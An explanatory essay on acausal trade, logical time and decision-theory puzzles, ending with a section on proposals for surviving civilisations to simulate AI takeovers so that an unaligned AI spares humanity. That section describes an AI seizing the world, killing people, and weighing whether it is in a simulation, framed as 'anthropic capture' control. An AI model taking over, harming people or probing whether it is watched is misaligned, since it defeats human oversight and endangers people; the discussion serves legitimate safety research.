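# Logical time and acausal trade: whether distant agents can affect a civilisation's outcome

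## Background: how choices can be linked without cause and effect

Acausal trade is a speculative form of cooperation between agents who can never contact or affect each other. Each does something the other wants because it predicts that the other will do the same. The idea grew out of a few old puzzles in decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose. In these puzzles, two choices reliably match although neither causes the other.

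### A prisoner's dilemma against a copy

The simplest of these puzzles is a version of the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter (1985), in *Metamagical Themas*, used the following payoffs in dollars. The first number in each cell is the player's own.

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
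|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Player defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Now suppose the other player is an exact copy of the first, in an identical room so far away that no signal can travel between them before both have chosen. The first player cares only about her own winnings. All of her reasoning, including any last-minute trick she tries, also happens in the other room.

If she accepts *causal decision theory*, the view that one should choose the act with the best expected effects, she will defect. If the copy cooperates, she gets $5 by defecting and $3 by cooperating; if the copy defects, she gets $1 by defecting and nothing by cooperating. Her act has no effect on the copy, so the probability *p* that the copy cooperates is the same whatever she does. On average, she gets 3*p* dollars by cooperating and 5*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 4*p*, by defecting. Defecting is therefore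 always better, by 1 + *p* dollars. The copy reasons the same way, so both defect and each gets $1.

*Evidential decision theory* is the view that one should choose the act that would be the best news to learn one had chosen. If she learned that she had cooperated, she could infer that the copy had too and that she would get $3, whereas learning that she had defected would mean getting $1, so on this view she should cooperate.

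She also cooperates if she follows *logical decision theory*, a family of views (including functional and updateless decision theory) on which one chooses as if fixing the output of one's decision procedure wherever it runs. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, compare such cases to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If someone enters 6288 + 1048 on each, both display 7336, even though no wire connects them. The player's deliberation is likewise one computation run in two rooms. She gets $3 if it ends in "cooperate" and $1 if it ends in "defect". *Logical dependence* is this relation between two choices that follow from the same or similar reasoning, with no signal passing between them.

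In *Ensuring Two Bird Deaths With One Throw* (1991), the philosopher John Leslie imagined a universe with two mirror-image halves. A man who throws a stone at a bird in one half can be sure that his double is throwing a stone at a bird in the other. Leslie held that the man "quasi-causes" the second bird's death rather than causing it, and that this is just as good for getting the bird killed. The relation runs both ways, since the double quasi-causes the man's throw to the same extent. Anyone who hopes to affect a distant agent this way must therefore accept that the agent affects her in the same sense.

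The copy need not be perfect. Suppose the two choices match only 80% of the time, a case from *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020). With the payoffs above, and by evidential or logical reasoning, cooperating is worth 0.8 × 3 = $2.40, while defecting is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 5 = $1.80. The two options are worth the same at a match rate of 5/7, about 71%. Below that rate, followers of all three theories defect.

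### Newcomb's problem

A much weaker link is enough when the stakes are different. The standard example is a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box. A predictor put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she predicted that the agent would take only that box, and left it empty if she predicted that the agent would take both. She has since gone away. The agent can now take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing").

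A causal decision theorist takes both. The million is either there or not, and the extra $1,000 is welcome in either case. Evidential and logical decision theorists take one box, provided that the predictor is accurate enough. Let *q* be the probability that she predicts correctly, whichever choice the agent makes. One-boxing is worth *q* × 1,000,000 on average. Two-boxing is worth a sure 1,000, plus the million in those cases where the predictor got it wrong, which comes to 1,000 + (1 − *q*) × 1,000,000. So one-boxing is ahead when

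*q* × 1,000,000 > 1,000 + (1 − *q*) × 1,000,000

2*q* × 1,000,000 > 1,001,000

*q* > 0.5005.

Anything over 50.05% is enough. A predictor barely better than a coin would do.

David Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, gave the general formula for the threshold as (1 + *r*)/2, where *r* is the ratio of the small prize to the large one. He also argued that the prisoner's dilemma and Newcomb's problem are the same puzzle. In his version of the dilemma, each player may take a thousand dollars, and each gets a million if and only if the other player leaves her thousand alone. Each player's choice then serves as the prediction of the other's. Another person in the same predicament is enough to create a Newcomb problem, without a superhuman predictor or a copying machine, if the two are even slightly more likely to choose alike than they would be by chance.

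Lewis himself would still have defected, however alike the players were, because a player's choice about the thousand doesn't affect whether she gets the million. One-boxers answer that they end up rich. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes the causal decision theorists' reply, which is that the problem rewards irrationality. A causal theorist can agree that it is wise to cultivate a disposition to one-box before the prediction, and still hold that one-boxing is irrational when the time comes to choose.

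Most decision theorists side with Lewis. According to the *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, an analysis of a poll of academic philosophers, 39% of 1,071 respondents favoured two boxes and 31% favoured one. Among the 48 decision theorists in the sample, 73% favoured two boxes and 21% favoured one. This doesn't settle who is right, but arguments based on evidential or logical decision theory start from a minority position in the field.

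Evidential and logical decision theory also disagree with each other, for example about a case in which smoking is harmless but an arterial lesion causes both a love of smoking and a fatal cancer. The standard form of evidential decision theory says one should abstain, because smoking would be evidence of having the lesion. Yudkowsky and Soares say one should smoke, because the lesion does not model or predict anybody's decision and so does not depend on it. This difference matters a good deal for distant agents. An evidential decision theorist can count any correlation that makes her choice evidence about a stranger's, while a logical decision theorist can count only correlations that come from shared reasoning or from one agent modelling the other.

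### Logical facts and logical uncertainty

A *logical fact* is a truth that reasoning alone can settle, such as a digit of pi or the output of a given program. *Logical uncertainty* is uncertainty about a logical fact that one has not worked out. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) gives the example of whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. A computer can calculate the answer almost at once, without observing the world. A person without a computer would sensibly put the chance at about one in ten.

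Standard probability theory rules out that sensible answer. A reasoner who obeys its rules gives every logical truth a probability of 1, so if the digit is in fact a 7, she must be as sure of it as she is that 1 + 1 = 2. *Logical Induction* (2016) presents an algorithm that avoids this by treating statements like shares on a stock market, with prices in place of probabilities. Roughly, no trader who has limited computing time and will risk only a limited amount can make unlimited profits from these prices. If the late digits of pi are hard to predict, the price of "the *n*th digit is a 7" settles at around 10% for large *n*.

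The same method works for statements about what other agents will do. In *Math for AI safety* (2026) the statement on the market is that an opponent's program cooperates. This is a logical fact like any other, because what a program does with a given input follows from the program and the input. The player facing her copy may therefore lack no information about the physical world at all. She may know exactly which program is running in the other room, and still not know what it will do until she has made up her own mind. *Embedded Agency* (2019) has the general version: an agent could be certain which universe she is in and yet uncertain about most of what follows from that. (Some logical facts have to be worked out before others, and this ordering is what people mean by "logical time".)

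Suppose the player's procedure in fact outputs "cooperate". When she asks what would happen if it output "defect", she is asking about something logically impossible, like 6288 + 1048 having a different sum. A claim about what would be the case if some logical fact were different is a *logical counterfactual*, and nobody has a satisfactory account of which ones are true. Yudkowsky and Soares call this the main drawback of their theory relative to causal decision theory, but they regard it as a technical difficulty because mathematicians reason comfortably about conjectures that may turn out to be contradictions. Critics include the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who calls the theory's recommendation in the copy case insane.

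### Universes out of reach

Everything so far could apply to two people in locked rooms, but the arguments about civilisations involve agents much further away. Some would live in distant regions of our own universe. Light has a finite speed and space is expanding, so if the universe is big enough, there are places from which no signal will ever reach us. Others would live in different branches of quantum mechanics. On the many-worlds interpretation, which the physicist Hugh Everett proposed in the 1950s, every possible result of a quantum event happens, each in its own branch, and the branches then develop separately. *Branch weight* is the share of quantum probability that a set of branches carries. If an atom has a 30% chance of decaying in the next hour, the branches in which it decays carry 30% of the total weight. Someone who asks how much of the future contains a surviving civilisation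 is asking about weight, since a simple count of branches has no clear meaning. By far the most speculative idea is the hypothesis that every mathematically possible world exists, including worlds with quite different physics, which some people take seriously. Chance events can turn out differently across all these places, but mathematical facts, such as the 87,653rd digit of pi, are the same everywhere.

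### Acausal trade

In the copy case, the two players are the same in every respect that matters. But in acausal trade, according to *Acausal Trade* on LessWrong, a forum where much of the discussion has taken place, the traders need not resemble each other or share any goals. Neither needs direct evidence that the other exists; an estimate of how likely such a partner is to exist is enough.

The article has a toy example with two agents, one of whom values time and the other space. Each may be in a universe where time is plentiful or one where space is. Suppose, for illustration, that the odds are even, and that an agent can produce either 10 units of value from the plentiful resource or 1 unit from the scarce one. An agent who always serves her own goal can expect 5.5 units, the average of 10 and 1. If both agents instead use whichever resource is plentiful to benefit whoever values it,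 each can expect 5 units from her own universe and 5 from the other agent's, for a total of 10.

Each agent loses half a unit on average by doing the favour. Her expected return is 5 units multiplied by the probability that there is a partner who does her part if and only if the agent does hers, so the trade is worth making when that probability is above 10%. A partner who would help anyway, or who would never help, gives the agent no reason to do the favour. No court or concern for reputation enforces the bargain, so it holds only if each side can predict the other well enough to foresee cheating. The agents must also care about what happens in places they will never see. This last condition is perhaps less exotic than it sounds, since people already care about strangers in faraway countries and even about the sufferings of the long dead.

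The idea can be traced fairly clearly to 1983, when Hofstadter wrote to twenty friends and asked each to choose a single move to play against all nineteen others, at the payoffs in the table above. If everyone cooperated, each would get $57; if everyone defected, $19. He argued that ideal reasoners given the same problem must reach the same answer, just as two schoolchildren at opposite ends of America who divide 507 by 13 will both get 39. He used the word *superrational* for reasoners who count on each other to see this. Fourteen of his friends defected, for $43 each, and six cooperated, for $15 each. One of the six had flipped a coin. Two friends picked at random would have made the same choice about 56% of the time, well short of the 71% needed at these payoffs for cooperating to be the better choice. The argument from shared reasoning may therefore need reasoners who are much more alike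 than a group of clever people.

In *Good and Real*, Gary Drescher (2006) analysed the prisoner's dilemma and Newcomb's problem as part of a defence of genuine choice in a deterministic universe. His version of cooperation relied on agents similar enough for each to infer the other's behaviour from her own. From about 2007, writers on blogs and forums began to ask whether people could restrain a dangerous AI by committing to simulate it, and whether agents in different quantum branches could strike bargains. The phrase "acausal trade" was in the title of a LessWrong post by July 2011, and new posts on the subject were still appearing there in the spring of 2026. These discussions leave open whether what happens to a civilisation can depend on the choices of agents it will never meet, and on the logical facts it shares with them.

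## Logical time: ordering events by what must be worked out first

Two agents in universes that never interact have no common clock, so neither acts before the other in any physical sense. The same is true of two agents in our universe who are too far apart for a signal from either to reach the other before it acts. *Logical time* is an informal ordering that covers such cases. It places a fact or computation before whatever somebody works out from it.

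Abram Demski (2018), in *In Logical Time, All Games are Iterated Games*, introduced the idea with an example from chess. A player considering a bishop move plays the game out in her head, loses within several moves, and decides to leave the bishop where it is. The imagined game is never played on a board, but her real move depends on how it goes, so it is logically earlier than the move. It belongs to her *logical past*, the facts and computations that her reasoning draws on.

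Demski warns readers not to take logical time too seriously. He offers it as an aid to intuition, has no interest in defining it formally, and says it adds nothing formal to an account of logical counterfactuals. Calling one fact earlier than another roughly means that the second might have been different if the first had been, but not the other way round. Anyone who doubts that such claims make sense will also doubt that logical time does.

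The name has its critics too. Gordon Seidoh Worley, commenting on Demski's post, found "logical" an odd word and preferred "functional", since the idea treats time by what it does and not by what it is made of. Demski could see the sense in that but liked the paradox in "logical time": logical truths are timeless, yet anyone proving them has to prove some before others. (The "logical clocks" of distributed computing are unrelated; they number events on networked machines so that sending a message always counts as earlier than receiving it.)

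### Prediction and the hitchhiker

In a puzzle known as Parfit's hitchhiker, after the philosopher Derek Parfit, a woman is stranded in the desert without money. A driver will take her to town if he expects her to pay him when they get there, and he is good at reading faces. Once in town, she has nothing to gain by paying. But if she wouldn't pay, the driver can tell, and he leaves her to die.

Demski casts the driver as Paul Ekman, a psychologist known for his work on facial expressions. Ekman has never met this woman, but he has met many other people whose minds run computations much like hers. On Demski's account, a logical fact that governs how expressions go with behaviour comes much earlier than either the ride or the payment. Ekman has learned this fact from other people and now applies it to her. His forecast comes before her decision in clock time, but both come after that fact in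 logical time.

According to a commenter called dranorter, the term owes much of its appeal to a variant of this story. Ekman has already caught the hitchhiker lying, and she wants a second chance. Repeating the promise isn't enough, even if he misses the lie this time, because she is still the person who had to lie a moment ago. She has to show him that some logical time has passed. In an imagined first round, a version of her got the ride and didn't pay. Ekman took note, and in the next round a version of her who hadn't expected this died in the desert. The hitchhiker has to convince him that she has learned from both rounds and that she won't change her mind on the way to town, since more thinking could carry her further into the logical future.

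Demski says that, in general, predicting something means trying to be logically later than it, so two agents who try to predict each other are competing to be later. But in games like chicken, where two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses, being earlier is in a sense an advantage.

The main concept in standard game theory is the *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies in which no player could do better by changing only her own. It is as if every player had chosen after seeing what the others chose. Demski regards this as a loop in logical time and doesn't decide whether such loops are possible or a flaw in the theory.

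### Ordering facts by their proofs

Demski gives two models that make the ordering more definite. In the first, a machine proves every theorem of some system of logic in order of proof length, shortest first. A theorem's place in logical time is the moment when the machine proves it. The theorem that 7 is prime comes early, while a theorem stating the output of a program that runs for a trillion steps comes very late if the only proof is a record of the whole run. Someone who asks what would follow if a theorem were false can then hold the earlier theorems fixed and let the later ones vary.

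This model allows loops. In one example, an agent facing Newcomb's problem can consult an oracle, an imaginary device that finds proofs of any length. The predictor has no oracle but has a stronger logic, with extra axioms that make the proofs of some facts much shorter, and uses one of these short proofs to predict the agent. To the agent, who has only the weaker logic, the predictor's answer looks like a fact with a short proof, and so like something early that she can't influence. She therefore takes both boxes, although an outside observer can see that agents who act as if they control the predictor end up richer.

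Logical time doesn't give a single order here because it has two dimensions. The agent is later in proof length and the predictor is later in logical strength, so each comes after the other in one dimension.

### Forecasts that arrive before the proof

The second model uses logical induction, which treats beliefs as market prices. These prices can be accurate long before a proof is found. *Logical Induction* gives the example of a slow program that always outputs 0, 1 or 2, although no general proof of this exists. The only way to prove it for a particular input is to run the program. Suppose the first run takes a day and each later run takes ten times as long as the one before, so that the tenth takes a billion days. For all large enough *n*, a logical inductor will still assign a probability close to 1, by day *n*, that the *n*th output is 0, 1 or 2. If its prices kept falling short of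 this, a trader could keep buying shares at, say, 90 cents that would each eventually pay a dollar, and so make unlimited profits.

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* compares this to how the mathematician G. H. Hardy checked Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas. After verifying enough of them, Hardy could trust new ones that he was far from being able to prove.

A logical inductor also eventually learns to predict what stronger logics would prove. Extra axioms and extra computing time therefore have much the same effect, so Demski can merge the two dimensions into one. An agent and a predictor can still forecast each other well. As long as an agent settles into a reliable pattern of choices, an inductor that has run for only a short time can predict her from what similar agents did in similar situations, even if she has far more computing power. But the forecast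 can be wrong, because the only way to be certain what a computation will output is to run it, and the later agent always adds a little information that the forecast lacked. The forecast therefore comes before the decision in logical time, which removes the loop.

What remains is a good guess, which is enough in many of the puzzles, Newcomb's problem among them.

The model has two limitations for agents who use it to make decisions. The theorems guarantee that prices will be right from some day onwards, but give no useful limit on when that day comes. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* also acknowledges that it is unclear whether an inductor has sensible beliefs about logical counterfactuals, which an agent needs to work out what would happen if she chose differently.

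### Garrabrant on time and belief

Scott Garrabrant, one of the inventors of logical induction, had used the idea before Demski's post. He sorts facts by their relation to a given agent. Her past is what she has observed, and her future is what she controls. Everything else is "space-like separated" from her, a term he borrows from relativity. She could work out such a fact before or after making her decision, and the fact and the decision would not alter each other.

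He argues that ordinary probability suits only this last group. She doesn't need it for her past, which she knows. It doesn't suit her future because the usual arguments for obeying the rules of probability assume that believing something doesn't make it more or less true, and that assumption fails for things she controls.

Suppose a friend with a precise brain scanner asks you how likely it is that, at ten tomorrow morning, you will give this very claim a probability below 80%. The claim becomes false if you grow confident that it is true, and true if you grow doubtful. According to a theorem stated in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, a logical inductor's probability for this kind of claim moves ever closer to the threshold. On the day, it is so near 80% that the inductor can't predict which side the scanner will report.

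In acausal trade, an agent's belief about a distant partner may therefore be more than a forecast. If the partner's choice depends on the same reasoning as the agent's, the agent may change that choice by settling on a belief about it.

Garrabrant returned to the subject in *Saving Time* (2021), an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in Berkeley. He writes that an agent is a mechanism through which the future affects the past, because she models the consequences of an act and then acts based on them. He was worried that this could create loops. In Newcomb's problem, the boxes are physically filled before the agent chooses, but it is also natural to think of the choice as coming first.

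His other example is a pair of programs called FairBots, which Patrick LaVictoire and several colleagues studied. A FairBot plays the prisoner's dilemma against another program whose code it can read. It searches for a proof, up to some very large length, that the other program will cooperate with it, and cooperates only if it finds one. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, though it may seem that each would get stuck waiting for the other. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in logic which says that if a system can prove that a particular statement is true if provable, then it can prove the statement itself. If there were a proof that both FairBots cooperate, both would find it and cooperate, so the statement would be true. The theorem therefore applies, and the proof exists. Garrabrant wants to say that each program's cooperation causes the other's.

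He hopes to resolve the loops by separating a thing from an abstract model of it. A model of the agent's choice comes before the boxes are filled, and the boxes are filled before the agent chooses. With the FairBots, an abstract proof of cooperation comes before either program runs.

The best existing theory of causes, developed by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, doesn't handle this well. It represents causes as arrows between variables. Details fully determine their summary, so the natural arrow runs from details to summary, but Garrabrant needs the summary to come first. He could put it first by hand, but he could then add a second copy after the details, and the theory has no rule for deciding which copy belongs where.

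His replacement, *Finite Factored Sets*, is a new mathematical account of time. It begins with the problem of inferring the order of events and leaves the application to agents for later work. In a podcast interview, *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant* (2021), Daniel Filan raised the complication that models are sometimes mistaken, in which case a model isn't strictly determined by the thing it models. Garrabrant agreed.

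### One-shot games as repeated games

In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player can use her current move to reward or punish the other's earlier moves (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Prisoner's Dilemma*). The best-known strategy of this kind is *tit-for-tat*, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. A game played only once has no earlier round to respond to, but Demski's central claim is that in logical time it does. An agent works out what to do by looking at similar problems that are small enough to examine, including the same game played by the same two players after less thought.

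Suppose both players follow the same rule. A player with no time to think cooperates. A player with *n* steps of thought works out what the other does with *n* − 1 steps and copies that move. At zero steps, both cooperate. At one step, each copies the other's zero-step move, so both cooperate again. The same holds at every level above, and each player gets $3 at the payoffs used earlier. This result depends entirely on the starting moves. If both players had started by defecting, they would defect at every level and get $1 each. If only one had, they would take turns exploiting each other from one level to the next and average $2.50 each.

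If one player considers other rules while her opponent keeps copying, her winnings in dollars depend on how many steps of thought the players have.

| Her rule | 4 steps | 5 steps | 6 steps | 7 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy at every level | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Copy, but defect at 5 steps | 3 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Cooperate, but defect at 5 steps | 3 | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| Defect at every level | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

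Suppose the only game actually played is the one at five steps. Her opponent will copy what she does with four steps, which is to cooperate, and nothing she does with five steps can change that. So she might as well defect and take $5, since the $0 in the next column comes from a game that nobody will play.

But this reasoning works just as well at four steps, or at three. If it persuades her at five, it persuades her at four. Her opponent, copying her four-step move, then defects as well, and she ends up with $1. When she settles on a way of reasoning she is choosing a whole row of the table, and cooperation throughout gives her $2 more than defection throughout at every level except the bottom one. (At zero steps her opponent cooperates regardless, so a defector gets $5 there.)

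She could escape this argument if something made five steps special, such as knowing that five steps is the real game. Players of an ordinary repeated game face the same problem in the last round, when nobody is left to punish them for defecting. Cooperation is therefore safer if she can't tell which level is real. Defecting at one level wins her an extra $2 if that level is real and costs her $3 if the next one is, so she loses money on average when the two are about equally likely.

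*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) builds this uncertainty into a program. Each player submits a program that can read the other's code. If both programs simply run each other and copy the result, they never finish. Oesterheld's program instead cooperates outright with some small probability, say 1%, and otherwise runs the opponent's program and copies the result. When two such programs meet, each runs the other until the 1% chance comes up, which takes about a hundred runs on average. Every program in the chain then copies that cooperation, and both players get $3. A program that always defects against Oesterheld's gets $5 one time in a hundred and $1 otherwise, or $1.04 on average. In an interview, Filan's *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), Oesterheld calls the idea behind the program "instantaneous tit-for-tat".

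A commenter on LaVictoire's post proposed a series of programs that makes the cost of cooperating clearer. The level-0 program always cooperates. The level-1 program treats its opponent as the opponent treats level 0, and each higher level likewise copies how the opponent treats the level below it. Against level 0 alone, the opponent does best by defecting, which earns $5. But then level 1 defects, and so does every higher level if the opponent keeps making the best move against each program. To start cooperation, the opponent has to accept a loss once, either by cooperating with level 0 for $3 instead of $5, or by cooperating with a program that defects, for nothing instead of $1. After that, the opponent can earn $3 at every higher level.

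### Agents who look only at the decision in front of them

An agent can learn from all these smaller games and still fail to cooperate. Demski notes that agents who decide by logical induction end up, more or less, in *correlated equilibria*. In a correlated equilibrium the players' moves may be coordinated, as when drivers obey a traffic light, but no player who knows her own move could expect to gain by switching. In the prisoner's dilemma defecting pays more whatever the other player does, so the only correlated equilibrium is mutual defection. These agents consider only what they will get from their one decision, and Demski observes that they get less even from that decision as a result.

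The proof in *Logical Inductors Converge to Correlated Equilibria (Kinda)* depends on the assumption that, in the long run, an agent's own move gives her no information about what the others will do. This fails, for example, against a much stronger inductor that can simulate her. It also seems to fail when a player faces her exact copy, because she can infer the copy's move from her own. A commenter asked whether the assumption had been proved in any interesting case, such as perfectly symmetric players. Because of this assumption, the result applies most directly to agents who have already stopped treating their choices as linked, and it shows little about whether linked agents could do better.

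### Too many stable outcomes

Turning a single game into a repeated one also introduces a well-known problem, which is that many different outcomes can be stable. By the *folk theorem*, roughly, patient players can sustain almost any outcome that they can jointly bring about and that gives each player more than she could guarantee herself if the others did their worst to her. In the prisoner's dilemma that guarantee is $1, since someone who always defects never gets less. Both players cooperating every time is therefore stable, but so is an arrangement where one always cooperates and the other defects every second round. The first player then averages $1.50 and the second $4, and the first accepts this because she would get only $1 a round from then on if she rebelled. It can also be stable for both players to defect nearly all the time.

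Demski sees this as a serious difficulty, because the usual tools of game theory offer little help in predicting which of these outcomes rational players would reach. Logical time makes cooperation possible in a single game without making it likely. In the worked example, both players happened to start by cooperating, but logical time did not require them to.

The players also can't reach a good outcome simply by learning. Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2006) argue in *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?* that learning can't be separated from teaching in a game with several learners. In their example, one player picks Up or Down and the other picks Left or Right.

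| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |
| **Down** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |

Down is better for the first player whatever the second does. But if she keeps playing Down, the second player learns to answer with Left, and she gets 2. If she keeps playing Up, he learns to answer with Right, and she gets 3. A player who only chose the best reply to what she had seen so far would never find this out.

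Demski points out that playing a whole repeated game many times to learn the best strategy for it is just playing a longer repeated game. A commenter, JenniferRM, thought that people do something like this anyway. For example, a fighter with limited time to train watches a big tournament, sees that grapplers often win, trains as a grappler and then fights on reflex. JenniferRM did not think this was close to the best approach.

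### Memory, and whose ordering counts

Another commenter, migueltorrescosta, asked why the players couldn't repeat the game while keeping only a running estimate of how often each move occurs, with no record of particular games. This would let them learn to play the one-shot game well without strategies like tit-for-tat. Demski replied that a player with no memory can't learn, and that if the learning method depends on past games, it reintroduces that kind of strategy. In chicken, for instance, a method could arrive at "always go straight" by checking whether going straight teaches the other driver to swerve.

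The commenter dranorter had some sympathy with the proposal. An agent can choose to stay in the logical past, for example by calculating what her opponent will do and refusing to look at part of the answer. If memory can be partial in many ways at every step, the rounds are no longer cleanly separate. dranorter thought this messier picture was closer to what logical time is really like. That would make the levels in the worked example a simplification, though the example needs very little memory, since each player only has to know one move from the level below.

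A harder question, also from dranorter, is why two agents would use the same ordering at all. If the hitchhiker and Ekman shared an idea of logical time, and knew that they did, she could prove that she remembered the imaginary earlier rounds as people prove they remember real ones, by mentioning a small detail or giving an agreed signal. But agents may have no reason to imagine the same series of games, and may not be able to. Nobody in the thread had an answer. The worked example assumes that each player's opponent is looking at the same game with one step less. If the opponent is looking at a different game, what the player would do with four steps of thought has no bearing on what the opponent does, and the argument for cooperating at five steps fails.

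Work on programs suggests how much has to be shared. Oesterheld's method works for two players, but with three, each program has to simulate two others, which each have to simulate two more, and the process may never end. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers. Each program uses the sequence to determine which round it is in, then passes the programs it simulates a shortened sequence that puts them in earlier rounds. A simulated program can't determine how many rounds come after its own, so it can't determine that it is in a simulation. Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem for games with any number of players when the programs share the sequence, and show that without it, programs that simulate one another can't reach every outcome that programs comparing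 each other's code can. Even with the shared sequence, the programs must be able to read one another's code, and agents in separate universes have neither the code nor a common source of random numbers.

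## The case that surviving civilisations can buy safety for those that fail

A civilisation that has survived some danger may know a lot about the versions of itself that didn't, because they share a history until the point where the branches separated. The most concrete argument that distant agents can affect what happens here relies on this.

In some branches, an *unaligned* AI, one whose goals differ from its makers', takes over the world. In others, people build a safe superintelligence, an AI that shares their goals and is far more capable than any human, and go on to settle much of the universe. According to the argument, the survivors can trade for the safety of people in the branches that failed.

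### The offer

In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, David Matolcsi (2024) proposes that survivors use a small part of their resources to simulate many societies on the verge of building powerful AI. The simulations have to be good enough that an AI that has just taken over can't tell it is in one. If computers can't run simulations this convincing, the survivors can set aside real planets, surround them with fake stars, and let life evolve there.

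When an AI takes over one of these worlds, the survivors watch what it does. To earn the reward, it must leave the people alone, prevent anyone from building another dangerous AI, and rewrite its own code so that it will let humans live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. It must do this before it becomes clever enough to find out whether it is in a simulation. The survivors then reveal themselves and give it ten planets in the real universe. If it harms the people or starts testing whether its world is real, they stop it and give it at most a computer to run on.

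An AI that really has taken over, in a branch where humanity failed, can't distinguish its position from that of the simulated AIs. Suppose it wants to make as many paperclips as possible, the stock example of a goal that has nothing to do with people. It loses one planet by sparing Earth if its world is real, and gains ten if its world is simulated. Once it has changed its code so that it can't harm the people on Earth, it can take the rest of the universe. The further it expands, the surer it will be that its world is real, since nobody would bother to simulate so much space, but it will still be unable to harm them.

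Matolcsi would give the ten planets to an AI that behaves well throughout, and would deduct some for each person it killed while taking over. He would give two to an AI that merely left some humans alive and free, or that killed everyone but kept them running as *uploads*, computer copies of their brains.

An earlier version of this idea dates from 2007, when Rolf Nelson suggested on the SL4 mailing list that people should publicly promise to recreate any rogue AI inside a simulation if a friendly AI came first. They would let the copy finish whatever calculation it cared about if it repented, but would switch it off before it could finish if it tried to destroy mankind. Nelson's blog page *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007) notes the resemblance to a 2004 paper by the philosopher Adam Elga, who concluded, with some discomfort, that a villain should surrender if he might be a copy who will otherwise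 be tortured. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) briefly discusses what he calls *anthropic capture*. The EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, defines this as a method of control in which an AI thinks it might be in a simulation and so tries to please whoever is running it.

Nelson's plan relied partly on a threat. Matolcsi tries to avoid threats because he thinks they are wrong and that a clever AI might refuse to give in to them. He wants even an uncooperative AI to end up glad that the survivors created it. He would prefer the simulated people to be actors or to have no experiences. If neither is possible, he would give them an afterlife good enough to make up for what they went through.

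### What the survivors would have to pay

The terms of the deal are easiest to see without the simulations. Let *p* be the branch weight of the survivors and *q* the weight of the branches where an AI takes over. The AI gives up *c* planets in each failed branch, and the survivors pay *x* planets in each of theirs. Suppose also that the AI values planets linearly, so that the billionth is worth as much to it as the first. Weighted by how much of reality each kind of branch makes up, it gains *p* × *x* planets and loses *q* × *c*. It accepts when

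*p* × *x* > *q* × *c*.

If surviving civilisations have a weight of 0.1, failed ones have a weight of 0.9, and the AI gives up one planet, the survivors must give it more than nine planets in return. Ten is just enough, because the AI's weighted gain is then 1 (10 × 0.1) and its weighted loss is 0.9 (1 × 0.9).

If the survivors' weight is one in a billion, they must give up about a billion planets. A large galaxy has 100 billion stars or more, so even with one planet per star, this is only about a hundredth of the galaxy's planets.

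The survivors always give up more planets, in weighted terms, than the AI does, because otherwise it would refuse. Matolcsi says the deal is therefore a bad one for anyone who values all planets full of happy people equally. It makes sense only for survivors who value a saved Earth more than an ordinary planet. If they value it as much as *v* spare planets, they gain when *q* × *v* is greater than *p* × *x*. Both sides can therefore gain whenever *v* is greater than *c*, as long as the survivors have enough planets to give. With the weights of 0.1 and 0.9, survivors who value Earth as much as a thousand planets should be willing to give up to 9,000, and the AI will accept any offer above nine.

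An AI that spares a planet's inhabitants may lose more from the delay to its expansion than from giving up the planet itself. The fastest way to conquer the universe might be to turn the whole Earth into a factory for space probes, which would leave it uninhabitable, so sparing the inhabitants could delay the AI a little. Matolcsi cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that each year of delay puts three more galaxies permanently out of reach, about one part in five billion of everything still reachable. The loss could be greater if aliens are expanding towards us and claim territory in the meantime. Matolcsi reasons that the nearest such aliens are probably at least 100 million light years away, since otherwise they would probably be here already, and he puts the loss from a year's delay at no more than one part in 100 million.

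The inequality turns these costs into minimum payments, if every branch has about the same amount of reachable space.

| What the AI gives up | Payment if survivors' weight is 0.1 | Payment if survivors' weight is one in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| One planet | 9 planets | About 1 billion planets |
| One year, no aliens | 27 galaxies | A fifth of the reachable universe |
| One year, with aliens nearby | 9 parts in 100 million of the universe | Ten whole universes |

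At a weight of 0.1, everything in the table takes only a small share of the survivors' resources. Matolcsi thinks they could easily spare one part in ten million for such trades, which is just enough for the most demanding case. He admits that at a weight of one in a billion, they could still buy a planet but would struggle to buy a year. Nate Soares, who wrote *Functional Decision Theory* with Yudkowsky, suspects that the survivors' weight could be far lower still, because facts about how hard the problem is may have almost settled the outcome.

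The delay may be shorter than a year. An AI could build its first factories on Mars, or could need the time anyway to make sure it can control the probes it sends out. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, expects keeping people alive to delay the AI by less than a month.

### Why simulate anything?

The same inequality would apply if nobody ran a simulation. Survivors could work out which kinds of AI would spare their makers, then use some of their own planets to serve those AIs' goals, for example by making paperclips. An AI that foresaw this would have a reason to spare Earth even if it was certain that its own world was real. This is a plain acausal trade, and Matolcsi regards his simulation proposal as basically the same thing.

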